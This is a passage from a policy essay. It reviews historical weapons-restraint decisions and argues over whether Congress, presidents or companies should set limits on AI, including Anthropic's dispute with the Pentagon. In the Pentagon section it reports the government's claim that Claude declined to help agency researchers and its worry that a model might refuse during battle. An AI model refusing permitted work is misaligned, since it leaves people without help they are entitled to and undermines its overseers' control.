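Once Germany was out of the race, almost nobody left the American project. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat did, because he had joined only to deter Hitler. He recalled in *Rotblat Account* that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Of the colleagues who had shared Rotblat's original motive, many told him they were staying to see whether the physics worked, some because they hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. Fear of a rival had started the programme, but the work continued without that fear.

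President Roosevelt decided in secret to pursue the bomb, and the War Department briefed a few members of Congress in 1944. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew, and it is hard to disagree, because the alternative was to risk a Nazi monopoly. That defence is much weaker for the last months of 1944. Belfield and Ruhl also think the American programme did lasting harm, because without it the Soviet Union could not have stolen its secrets and built its own bomb so quickly.

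Governments sometimes underestimate their rivals and sometimes overestimate them. Houghton, in a University of Maryland dissertation on American scientific intelligence, notes that the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, came almost four years earlier than American experts had expected. A decade later, many believed that the Soviet Union had a dangerous lead in intercontinental missiles, until a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American ones.

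### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, started a well-documented argument in the United States over whether to hold back from building the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". This weapon uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in hydrogen fuel. Nobody yet knew how to make one work, but in principle its designers could make it as powerful as they liked by adding fuel. On October 5, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an intensive effort to build it and so "stay ahead".

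The Commission referred the question to its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. They met on October 29 and 30. General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the project a better than even chance of success within five years, but no member endorsed an all-out effort. Six of the eight who attended wanted an unqualified American commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that building it would not deter the Russians from building their own, and that if the Russians ever used one, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. The committee also recommended producing more nuclear material and developing atomic weapons for the battlefield.

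The remaining two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that the president declare the bomb wrong on ethical grounds and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that the pledge would not need inspectors, because no country could be confident of such a weapon without exploding one, and other countries could probably detect the explosion, as American instruments had just detected the Soviet atomic test. If someone cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

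The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. It referred the matter to President Truman because, according to the memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners thought the final decision was not theirs to make. Truman appointed three officials to advise him. McGeorge Bundy, a former U.S. national security adviser, described what followed in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. The heads of the armed forces made almost the same argument to Truman that Speaker Johnson makes now. They told him that a Soviet monopoly on the weapon would be "intolerable" and that American restraint "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked Oppenheimer and his colleague James Conant why an American example should make Stalin hold back, and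 neither man gave him a convincing reason.

On January 31, 1950, Truman met his three advisers for seven minutes. According to one of Acheson's assistants, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. He also needed to know whether the Russians would build the hydrogen bomb if America proposed a mutual ban, how soon they could do so, and what America would lose by waiting to find out. Bundy found no evidence that anyone ever put the Fermi-Rabi proposal to Truman, or that Acheson studied it.

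Truman's order of January 31 was formally an instruction to continue work, and a second order about six weeks later made it an all-out programme. In between, the public learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had spied for Moscow. According to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the case had a definite influence on the second order. On February 9 reporters asked Truman whether the new weapon called for a fresh approach to the Soviet Union, and he said it did not, according to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists.

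#### Would Stalin have stopped?

Andrei Sakharov, who designed the first Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, wrote in 1989 that American restraint would not have made the Soviet Union give up the weapon. He argued that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, already understood its potential and would have taken an American halt either for a trick or for a sign of "stupidity or weakness", and exploited it. Gorelik (2020) translates the passage in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* and agrees with it. He dates the Soviet crash programme to June 1948, when the authorities drafted Sakharov's group, and points out that Soviet physicists were working on two designs well before Truman made any decision about the bomb.

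Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb and used the official record, gives a different account in *The Race Accelerates*. On his reading, the government's stated aim in 1948 was to test whether such a bomb was feasible, and the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* also describes that summer's work as a feasibility study. By mid-1949 Soviet scientists had recommendations ready for organising the research, but the leadership made no new decision on them until Truman's announcement. Four days later a Soviet committee took up the question, and on February 26 the Council of Ministers ordered the construction of a hydrogen bomb.

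The sequence suggests that Truman's announcement hastened the Soviet commitment, but it does not show that Stalin would otherwise have held back. Soviet scientists had tested their first atomic bomb only the previous August and may have been about to turn to the next weapon anyway. Sakharov knew the men in charge better than Western historians do, but he was a young physicist in 1950, and he died before Russia began declassifying the relevant documents in 1995. His judgement also applies mainly to a one-sided American halt. Stalin would have had less to exploit under a proposal that let the United States resume at once after any Soviet test.

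American progress both provoked and helped the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. After the first American test of a full-scale thermonuclear device, in November 1952, Beria told his scientists to make every effort to finish theirs. They exploded a bomb of about 400 kilotons in August 1953, but could not easily make the design much more powerful. Reports of an enormous American explosion in March 1954 convinced them that a better method existed. Within weeks they had found it, using radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a separate store of fusion fuel. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists on the American atomic bomb project, had foreseen some of this. In 1952 he wrote that if America publicly intensified its efforts, "we shall force the Russians even more into developing this weapon". His rival Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate, answered that the Soviets might already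 be ahead.

#### What would waiting have cost?

Strauss believed that the United States would have been at Moscow's mercy if it had started work on the hydrogen bomb only after a Soviet test. The first full-scale American test came 33 months after Truman's order. If the United States had done nothing until the Soviet test of August 1953 and then needed just as long, a rough estimate is that it would have had its own device around May 1956. That is about half a year after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb of the more powerful kind, in November 1955.

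If the United States had held back from the hydrogen bomb, a Soviet breakthrough would have been close to the worst outcome. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, expected that it would have led to a larger and better-supported American programme than the one of 1950. Theoretical research would have continued in the meantime, and the Soviet designers would have had no American explosions to learn from. Until the Americans caught up, they would still have had a far larger stock of atomic bombs and an atomic design, tested in November 1952, that was more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York judged that the advisers whom Truman overruled had been basically correct.

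Bundy found York's case persuasive on technical grounds but still thought Truman had chosen rightly between the two options he saw. He believed no president could have survived politically if he had renounced the weapon and the Soviet Union had then produced one. Congress would have punished him first. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word argument for the bomb and hinted at trouble if he refused. McMahon also had his staff study the bomb's implications for international control, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) published the study only after the decision.

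There is little reason to think a vote in Congress would have stopped the hydrogen bomb, but open debate might have put the third option, the Fermi-Rabi idea, in front of the president. Truman insisted on keeping even the existence of the question secret, and he hurried his decision when newspapers began to report it. The scientists obeyed the secrecy rules while the bomb's supporters lobbied. The Fermi-Rabi idea could work only until someone tested a hydrogen bomb, because it relied on watching for the first test to police a ban.

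### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States would destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence, whatever other countries did. Congress had been pressing the Army over its open-air tests and the transport of dangerous agents, but Nixon made the decision himself after a review by his officials.

American officials had little reliable information about the Soviet germ weapons programme and did not assume that Moscow would follow if the United States gave up its own. They concluded that the United States did not need these weapons even if the Soviet Union had them. Germs spread unpredictably, could infect the attacker's own troops, and did nothing that nuclear weapons could not do more reliably. They were also cheap, so a superpower that perfected them would be showing poorer countries how to threaten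 it. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would reply with nuclear weapons.

For a while the gesture seemed to work. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature in April 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Senate approved it in December 1974, and it came into force the following year.

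The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug industry and worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. At its height the whole Soviet effort employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote after he emigrated that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon had ended the American programme. They assumed the Americans had hidden it better, much as Sakharov thought Stalin would have reasoned.

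The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical evidence for the rival argument's first premise, that the enemy will do it anyway. The United States gave up its biological weapons, and the Soviet Union promised to do the same but secretly expanded its arsenal for nearly two decades. But the case counts against the third premise, that the rival's lead would do more harm than the limit prevented. There is no sign that the Soviet Union gained any military or diplomatic advantage from these weapons, because American nuclear weapons deterred their use. The known victims were Soviet citizens. By closing its own programme, the United States removed the risk of accidents that would harm its own citizens, whether or not the Soviet Union kept its promise.

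### Stopping nuclear tests, three times

Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty requiring it. The Soviet Union had announced a halt in March, just after finishing a series of tests. President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a permanent ban were to begin. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped. Eisenhower's advisers worried mainly that a country might cheat by muffling a small underground explosion and passing it off as an earthquake.

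The moratorium lasted almost three years. France, which had never joined it, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On August 30, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union publicly announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on September 1. It set off more than fifty explosions in about two months, including the largest ever, of about 50 megatons. A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet officials must have been planning it while their diplomats were still negotiating. Sakharov had told Nikita Khrushchev in person that summer that he opposed resuming tests, and Khrushchev had rebuked him in front of his colleagues.

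President John F. Kennedy had resisted advice to resume nuclear testing before the Soviet Union did. He ordered underground tests within two weeks of the Soviet resumption, but the United States, which had lost some months of preparation, did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. It had entered the moratorium well ahead, with nearly 200 tests to the Soviet Union's 80 or so, which partly explains why Moscow wanted to resume. A halt that preserves one country's lead gives the country behind a reason to end it. Beijing could see an American proposal for a joint AI pause as an attempt to preserve an American lead.

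Kennedy tried again on June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. He announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not, adding, "We will not be the first to resume." This time he stated a condition, and negotiations were already arranged. The Soviet press printed the speech in full. Within seven weeks, negotiators in Moscow agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

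Neither superpower seriously violated the 1963 test ban, and radioactive fallout declined sharply. But the treaty allowed underground testing. To win the military chiefs' support, Kennedy promised a vigorous underground programme and readiness to resume atmospheric tests if the treaty failed. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested above ground until 1980. The treaty reduced a public health hazard that both superpowers shared but did little to slow their arms race.

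Congress imposed the third halt. By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had extended the testing moratorium Mikhail Gorbachev had declared the previous autumn. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell attached an amendment to a spending bill. Their amendment stopped American nuclear tests for nine months, allowed a handful afterwards for limited purposes such as safety, and banned them from the end of September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. President George H. W. Bush objected strongly. His administration argued that it needed tests to keep the weapons safe and reliable, a concern more about America's own arsenal than Russia's. But on October 2, 1992 he signed the bill, which also funded a particle accelerator in his home state of Texas.

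Russia kept to its moratorium, and the American law also stopped Britain, which tested its bombs in Nevada. China carried out seven more tests before declaring a halt in July 1996, and France, which had paused in 1992, resumed for a few months in 1995 and early 1996. President Bill Clinton chose not to conduct the tests the amendment permitted. In September 1996 all five countries signed a treaty banning every nuclear explosion. The Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never come into force, but the American halt continued. China's extra tests probably helped it modernise its warheads but did not bring it close to American nuclear strength. The United States had conducted more than a thousand tests, and China a few dozen.

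### The supersonic airliner

In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted, the Senate by 51 to 46, to stop funding an American supersonic airliner, although other countries were developing their own. Britain and France were working on Concorde, and the Soviet Union's Tu-144 had flown before it. Since the 1960s the federal government had been paying most of the cost of developing the American plane, which Boeing was to build. Nixon and the industry warned that without the project the country would lose jobs and its lead in aviation, and American airlines would buy foreign aircraft. Opponents objected to the expense, the sonic boom and possible damage to the upper atmosphere.

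The warning that rivals would carry on was correct. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but airlines flew only 14, and British and French taxpayers never recovered what they had spent. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Boeing meanwhile sold large numbers of its slower, cheaper 747. The members of Congress who voted against an American supersonic airliner had judged its value better than those who wanted to race to build one. Their good judgment there is little evidence of AI's value, which has to be estimated separately, but the case shows that a person can accept that a rival will proceed and reasonably let it.

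### Missiles against satellites

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. China had also destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, as had the United States in 2008 and India in 2019. On April 18, 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would conduct no more destructive tests of this kind, and invited other countries to make the same promise. The administration acted without Congress. It wanted to establish a norm that would make future tests embarrassing, and did not expect Moscow or Beijing to agree quickly.

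More than 35 countries have joined the American pledge, announced by Vice President Kamala Harris in April 2022, not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Most are American allies that had never tested such a weapon. In December 2022, 155 members of the United Nations General Assembly voted for a resolution calling for the same commitment. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. No country is known to have blown up a satellite with a missile in the three years after the pledge. The pledge may have had little to do with this, since these tests had always been rare and their debris endangers the satellites of the country that fires. The United States also gave up little, because the pledge covers only destructive tests. It keeps its missiles and had already shown that they work.

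### The record, and how far it reaches

| Case | Who decided | What they expected of the rival | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942 | President, in secret | Germany was ahead or level | Had decided against a crash programme |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | President, in secret, under pressure from Congress | The Soviet Union could build it and would | Was studying it, then ordered construction within a month |
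| Test moratorium, 1958 | President | Might cheat underground | Stopped, then resumed openly after nearly three years |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | President, then Senate | Might agree if the limit was mutual | Agreed and largely complied |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | President; Senate approved the treaty in 1974 | Uncertain, and not decisive | Signed a treaty and secretly broke it |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Congress | Would carry on | Carried on, at a loss |
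| All nuclear tests, 1992 | Congress, over the president's objections | Russia had already stopped | Russia held back; China and France stopped by 1996 |
| Satellite-destroying tests, 2022 | President | Would probably not join | Russia and China refused, but no test is known in the next three years |

Eight cases are too few to calculate a meaningful success rate, and they are not a random sample. They are famous because something dramatic happened or because records later became available. A weapon that two countries quietly chose not to pursue leaves much less evidence. Six of the eight mainly involve Washington and Moscow, so they may reflect that relationship more than how rivals behave in general.

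Most of the limits covered things that are hard to hide. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground or scatters fallout, and a shattered satellite shows up on radar. Germ weapons were the exception, and cheating on those limits went unproven for years. AI looks more like germ weapons than nuclear tests in this respect, because a laboratory can train a model in an ordinary-looking building. Belfield and Ruhl add that a country can fake progress in AI, which could frighten a rival into trying to develop abilities that nobody has.

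AI also differs from the earlier cases because companies in both America and China already make large revenues from it. None of the weapons had customers outside governments, and the one technology meant to earn a profit failed to make one. A government that limited AI would therefore have to overcome a domestic industry as well as its fear of the rival. The Soviet government kept its germ weapons programme going even though no comparable industry was behind it.

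When the United States held back from a weapon, it had something else to fall back on. Nixon could abandon biological weapons because he had nuclear ones, and Oppenheimer's committee relied on the atomic stockpile when it proposed forgoing the hydrogen bomb. People who expect AI to give its first owner a decisive advantage fear losing that kind of protection. The hydrogen bomb was the only weapon in the post-war cases that either side thought might be decisive, and neither government held back from it.

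## Why should elected legislatures decide, and what counts against it?

Congress decided only two of the eight cases in the last section, the supersonic airliner and the nuclear test halt of 1992, and presidents decided the rest. Congress judged the airliner well, but two cases are too few to show that legislators understand technology better than presidents do. The argument for legislation is mostly about who has the right to impose a risk or a sacrifice on everyone else.

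### The claim to decide

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, which they call the all-affected principle. Drug researchers satisfy it by asking each trial volunteer for consent. A government can't do that for the risk of losing control of AI, because anyone who refused would face the danger anyway. Voting is the nearest substitute, since it gives people equal shares in a choice that has to be the same for all of them. The principle also applies to hawks who fear Chinese domination more than an AI accident. They would bear the consequences of a pause in AI development, so they deserve as much say in it as people with the opposite fear.

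Expertise can't replace voting, because people disagree about values as well as facts. In the earlier example, a limit was worth adopting if defeat was 20% as bad as a catastrophe, but not if it was 25% as bad. An engineer may be able to estimate how often AI systems escape control, but has no special knowledge of how many lives freedom from a foreign dictatorship is worth. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that majority voting is a respectful way to settle such questions, because it gives each person's view equal weight.

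Presidents also win elections, but a legislature includes the side that lost as well as the side that won, usually debates in public and records who voted for what. These differences matter most when the government itself wants to use a dangerous system, since the officials who want it would otherwise write their own rules.

The philosopher Seth Lazar asks three questions about the power that computing gives some people over others: what its holders use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to hold it. A company that sets sensible limits on AI may have a good answer to the first question but none to the third. Lazar adds that the powerful owe people explanations, because people must be able to find out whether the powerful are acting properly. Legislators can also fail to explain themselves, but their votes are on record and voters can remove them.

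Laws also last longer than companies' promises. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and its executives cited global competition for AI leadership. OpenAI had removed an explicit ban on military uses from its policies a year earlier. Congress can also repeal a law because of global competition, but its members have to vote on the repeal in public, and until then courts can make both companies and the government obey the law.

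Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, think that writers on AI governance often ask only whether rules produce good results. They argued in 2022 that rules also need at least a minimum of democratic control to be legitimate, and that much of the existing international governance of AI lacks it. Someone who expects a catastrophe can reply that a legitimate procedure is of little value if it ends in disaster. That is true, but it gives no reason to think company executives or presidents would avoid disaster more reliably.

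### Anthropic against the Pentagon

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that companies selling AI to the military accept its deployment for "any lawful use", according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic insisted that its contracts rule out using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved.

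Amodei gave a different reason for each exception in a statement that Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* reprints. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but said current AI was not reliable enough to run them and offered to help the Pentagon improve it.

The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove both safeguards. It threatened to drop the company, to label it a "supply chain risk", and to force the change through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic still refused. Hegseth then applied the label, which the government normally keeps for companies linked to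 foreign adversaries, and Trump told civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On the day the government cut Anthropic off, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems.

Besides its point of principle, the government had a practical worry that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government cited an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers, and a possible operation that Anthropic considered a breach of its terms of use. A commander has good reason to want to know in advance what a system will do, whoever wrote its rules.

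#### Should an unelected executive set the limit?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology and business newsletter Stratechery, asked what standard should decide how AI may be used, if not laws "passed by an elected Congress". Nobody elected Amodei, and the public cannot remove him. Thompson quoted Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, who asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military.

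Thompson called Luckey's democratic argument a good one, but his own argument was about power. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI really is that powerful, Thompson reasoned, no state will let a private company build it and insist on independence from the state. He concluded that Anthropic must leave the final decisions to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. This may be a sound prediction, but it does not show that the government would be in the right, since an official in Beijing could say the same to any Chinese company.

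Luckey's argument is the stronger one, and it would be decisive against a company that wanted to direct military operations. But Anthropic said that military decisions belonged to the department, and it refused only to supply its model for two uses, which left the Pentagon free to buy from another company. The refusal would be closer to a veto if no other company had a comparable model, so Thompson's worry becomes more serious as Anthropic's lead over its competitors grows.

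The best reply to Thompson is that Congress had not set the limits he wanted everyone to obey. "Any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does. Amodei's example was that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. The main rule on autonomous weapons was Directive 3000.09, which was written by the Pentagon, the same department that wants the weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but has never clearly defined them. In June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal.

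Thompson's remedy for surveillance is new laws and stronger oversight. Alan Raul, whose comments appear in Berkman Klein Center's *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, also wants a national policy on the most powerful AI. They differ from each other, and from Amodei, mainly over who should decide until Congress acts. Thompson thinks relying on an unelected executive leads towards despotism. But Congress can overrule a company's refusal with a single statute, while a surveillance system or weapon already in service is harder to withdraw. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, similarly argues in a paper that limits on weapons programmes become harder to add later, because the programmes gain supporters and armed forces come to depend on them.

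The argument that "the enemy will do it anyway" applies to only one of Anthropic's two exceptions, autonomous weapons. Thompson expects adversaries to build them and thinks the United States will have to do the same. The other exception is surveillance of Americans, which no Chinese decision makes necessary, and Thompson admits to "tremendous discomfort" about it.

#### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under the first law violated that law and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one.

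The difference came largely from the wording of the statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person". The Washington judges therefore did not need to find hostile intent. They thought it enough that Anthropic's training of the model could constrain military operations, and they excused the Pentagon for skipping procedures that the law required. They also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

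Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

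The litigation shows that courts can check a government that acts under a law but can do little without a relevant statute. Congress wrote both laws to protect the government's supply chain, and neither covers whether AI may kill without human approval or compile files on citizens.

#### The bills by Slotkin and Schiff

In March Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorization and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons. Slotkin accepts that the US is in a race with China but reaches the opposite conclusion from Speaker Johnson. "We must win the AI race against China," she said, adding that this required limits on the Pentagon's use of AI (CBS News, *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*).

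Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act on June 8. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, the bill would give a designated human commander final authority over any use of force involving AI weapons. The Pentagon would have to record how it selected targets, review weapons before fielding them and protect whistleblowers. The bill would also ban acquiring personal data in violation of federal privacy protections, but this would not address Amodei's complaint that the government can buy revealing data legally.

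Neither bill has become law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defense authorization bill that includes AI rules. Liang traces most of that text to a third proposal, by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. For other weapons it keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a system and that the system keep records of its target selection. Unlike Slotkin's bill, it would not require a person to authorize each killing. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

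On surveillance, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. Liang finds the committee's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. In her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin claims credit for the "first-ever guardrails" on the Pentagon's AI, although she voted against the bill because of its size and the war in Iran.

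In July the House passed its own defense bill, 216 to 212, with vaguer AI provisions that defer more to the Pentagon. That month a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing of November 17, reported that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass one before January 3, 2027, both bills expire and the work starts again under Democratic committee leaders.

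So ten months after Hegseth's order, leaving the decision to Congress still meant leaving it to the Pentagon. Elected representatives have also declined to protect companies in Anthropic's position. In March an amendment from Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, to stop federal agencies from retaliating against technology firms that limit the use of their products failed along party lines, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026). Luckey could fairly cite that vote, though the representatives who opposed the amendment were not voting for autonomous weapons.

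### Do legislators know enough?

Few members of Congress could explain how developers train a frontier model, but a group can sometimes judge better than its members. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is slightly more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. If each of the House's 435 members had a 55% chance of answering a factual question correctly, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, but if each had a 45% chance, it would be right only about 2% of the time. Members who vote with their party are not judging independently, and the House then does little better than the leaders of its larger party.

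Legislators therefore need good advice, and Congress has had less of it since 1995, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave members independent technical studies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties formed an AI caucus that month, which will respond to AI accidents by drawing on contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. The caucus is useful, but some of its advice will come from the companies whose accidents the members are trying to understand. The roundup also relays a report that some incoming committee leaders opposed a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their own committees' authority.

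The proposals on autonomous weapons show how technical a limit can become. ARI wants Congress to guarantee human operators at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system attacks. With less time, the group argues, operators approve whatever the machine recommends. That is risky because modern systems learn from data and can fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions, such as when a model trained on pictures of Houston examines pictures of Russia. But five seconds may be too long to stop an incoming missile, and a drone cannot receive human approval if an enemy has jammed its radio link. ARI accepts these points, and its proposal exempts urgent defensive systems and lets commanders waive the rule. Weapons testers should decide whether five seconds is the right number, since they could revise it more easily than Congress could.

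Legislatures have long dealt with such questions by setting the aim in a statute and letting a specialist agency set the numbers. This has become harder in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress now has to say plainly which decisions it is leaving to an agency.

Knowing much more than other people does not give an expert the right to decide for them. The philosopher David Estlund asks in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Anthropic's staff may well know better than any senator how reliable Claude would be in a weapon. Senators therefore have a strong reason to ask them, and the Pentagon has a reason to listen, but this knowledge does not give Amodei the right to decide how the country fights.

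### Who would end up writing the rules?

A legislature may also listen too closely to the companies it regulates. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain their own regulation, and that it mainly serves them. If a rule splits $1 billion equally among five companies and costs 100 million households $10 each, each company gains $200 million and will pay for lobbyists, while few households will spend time opposing the rule. Stigler found that in the 1930s, American states set looser limits on truck weight where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so competed less with trucks.

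AI companies might want rules that they can meet easily and newcomers cannot. Dave Karpf raises this suspicion about Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He grants that Amodei believes what he says, but notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. In Karpf's view, Amodei has consistently called only for regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every company to run the tests Anthropic already runs.

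Karpf mainly criticizes the first step of the plan, which would place outside evaluators inside each company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the law makes them. Without a legal requirement, he expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would soon apply to join the company they were checking. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR, the evaluator Amodei names, has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

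Karpf concludes that governments should force companies to accept oversight, and he cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already hold AI companies liable for harm much more aggressively. But legal authority doesn't guarantee good supervision. In its own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had seen serious weaknesses and acted too slowly. It also blamed looser standards that followed a 2018 law, which Congress passed after banks lobbied for it.

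Stigler's theory is therefore a serious problem for legislation, but a worse one for the alternatives. A company that regulates itself can set the rules it wants without lobbying anyone, and presidents can be lobbied too. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, despite the government's own warnings about China. Lau and colleagues report that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by the following May, though none had shipped, and that the public learned of the approvals when a House committee chairman released the licensing records.

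Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), distinguish strong capture, which makes a regulation worse than none at all, from weak capture, which makes it less useful but still worth having. A testing law that Anthropic helped to write would probably be weak capture if small developers were exempt and the government chose and paid the evaluators. It could become strong capture if its main effect was to shut out competitors. AI companies also disagree about policy. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and Nvidia has opposed them, so legislators can hear the objections to each company's position from the other.

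### People without a vote

The all-affected principle creates a problem for national legislatures as well as for companies. An American AI system that escaped control could harm people in Kenya or Japan, who cannot vote for Congress. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that applying the principle consistently would mean letting almost everyone in the world vote on almost everything. Erman and Furendal also treat AI governance as a global matter, so even a law that satisfied every American voter would not meet their standard.

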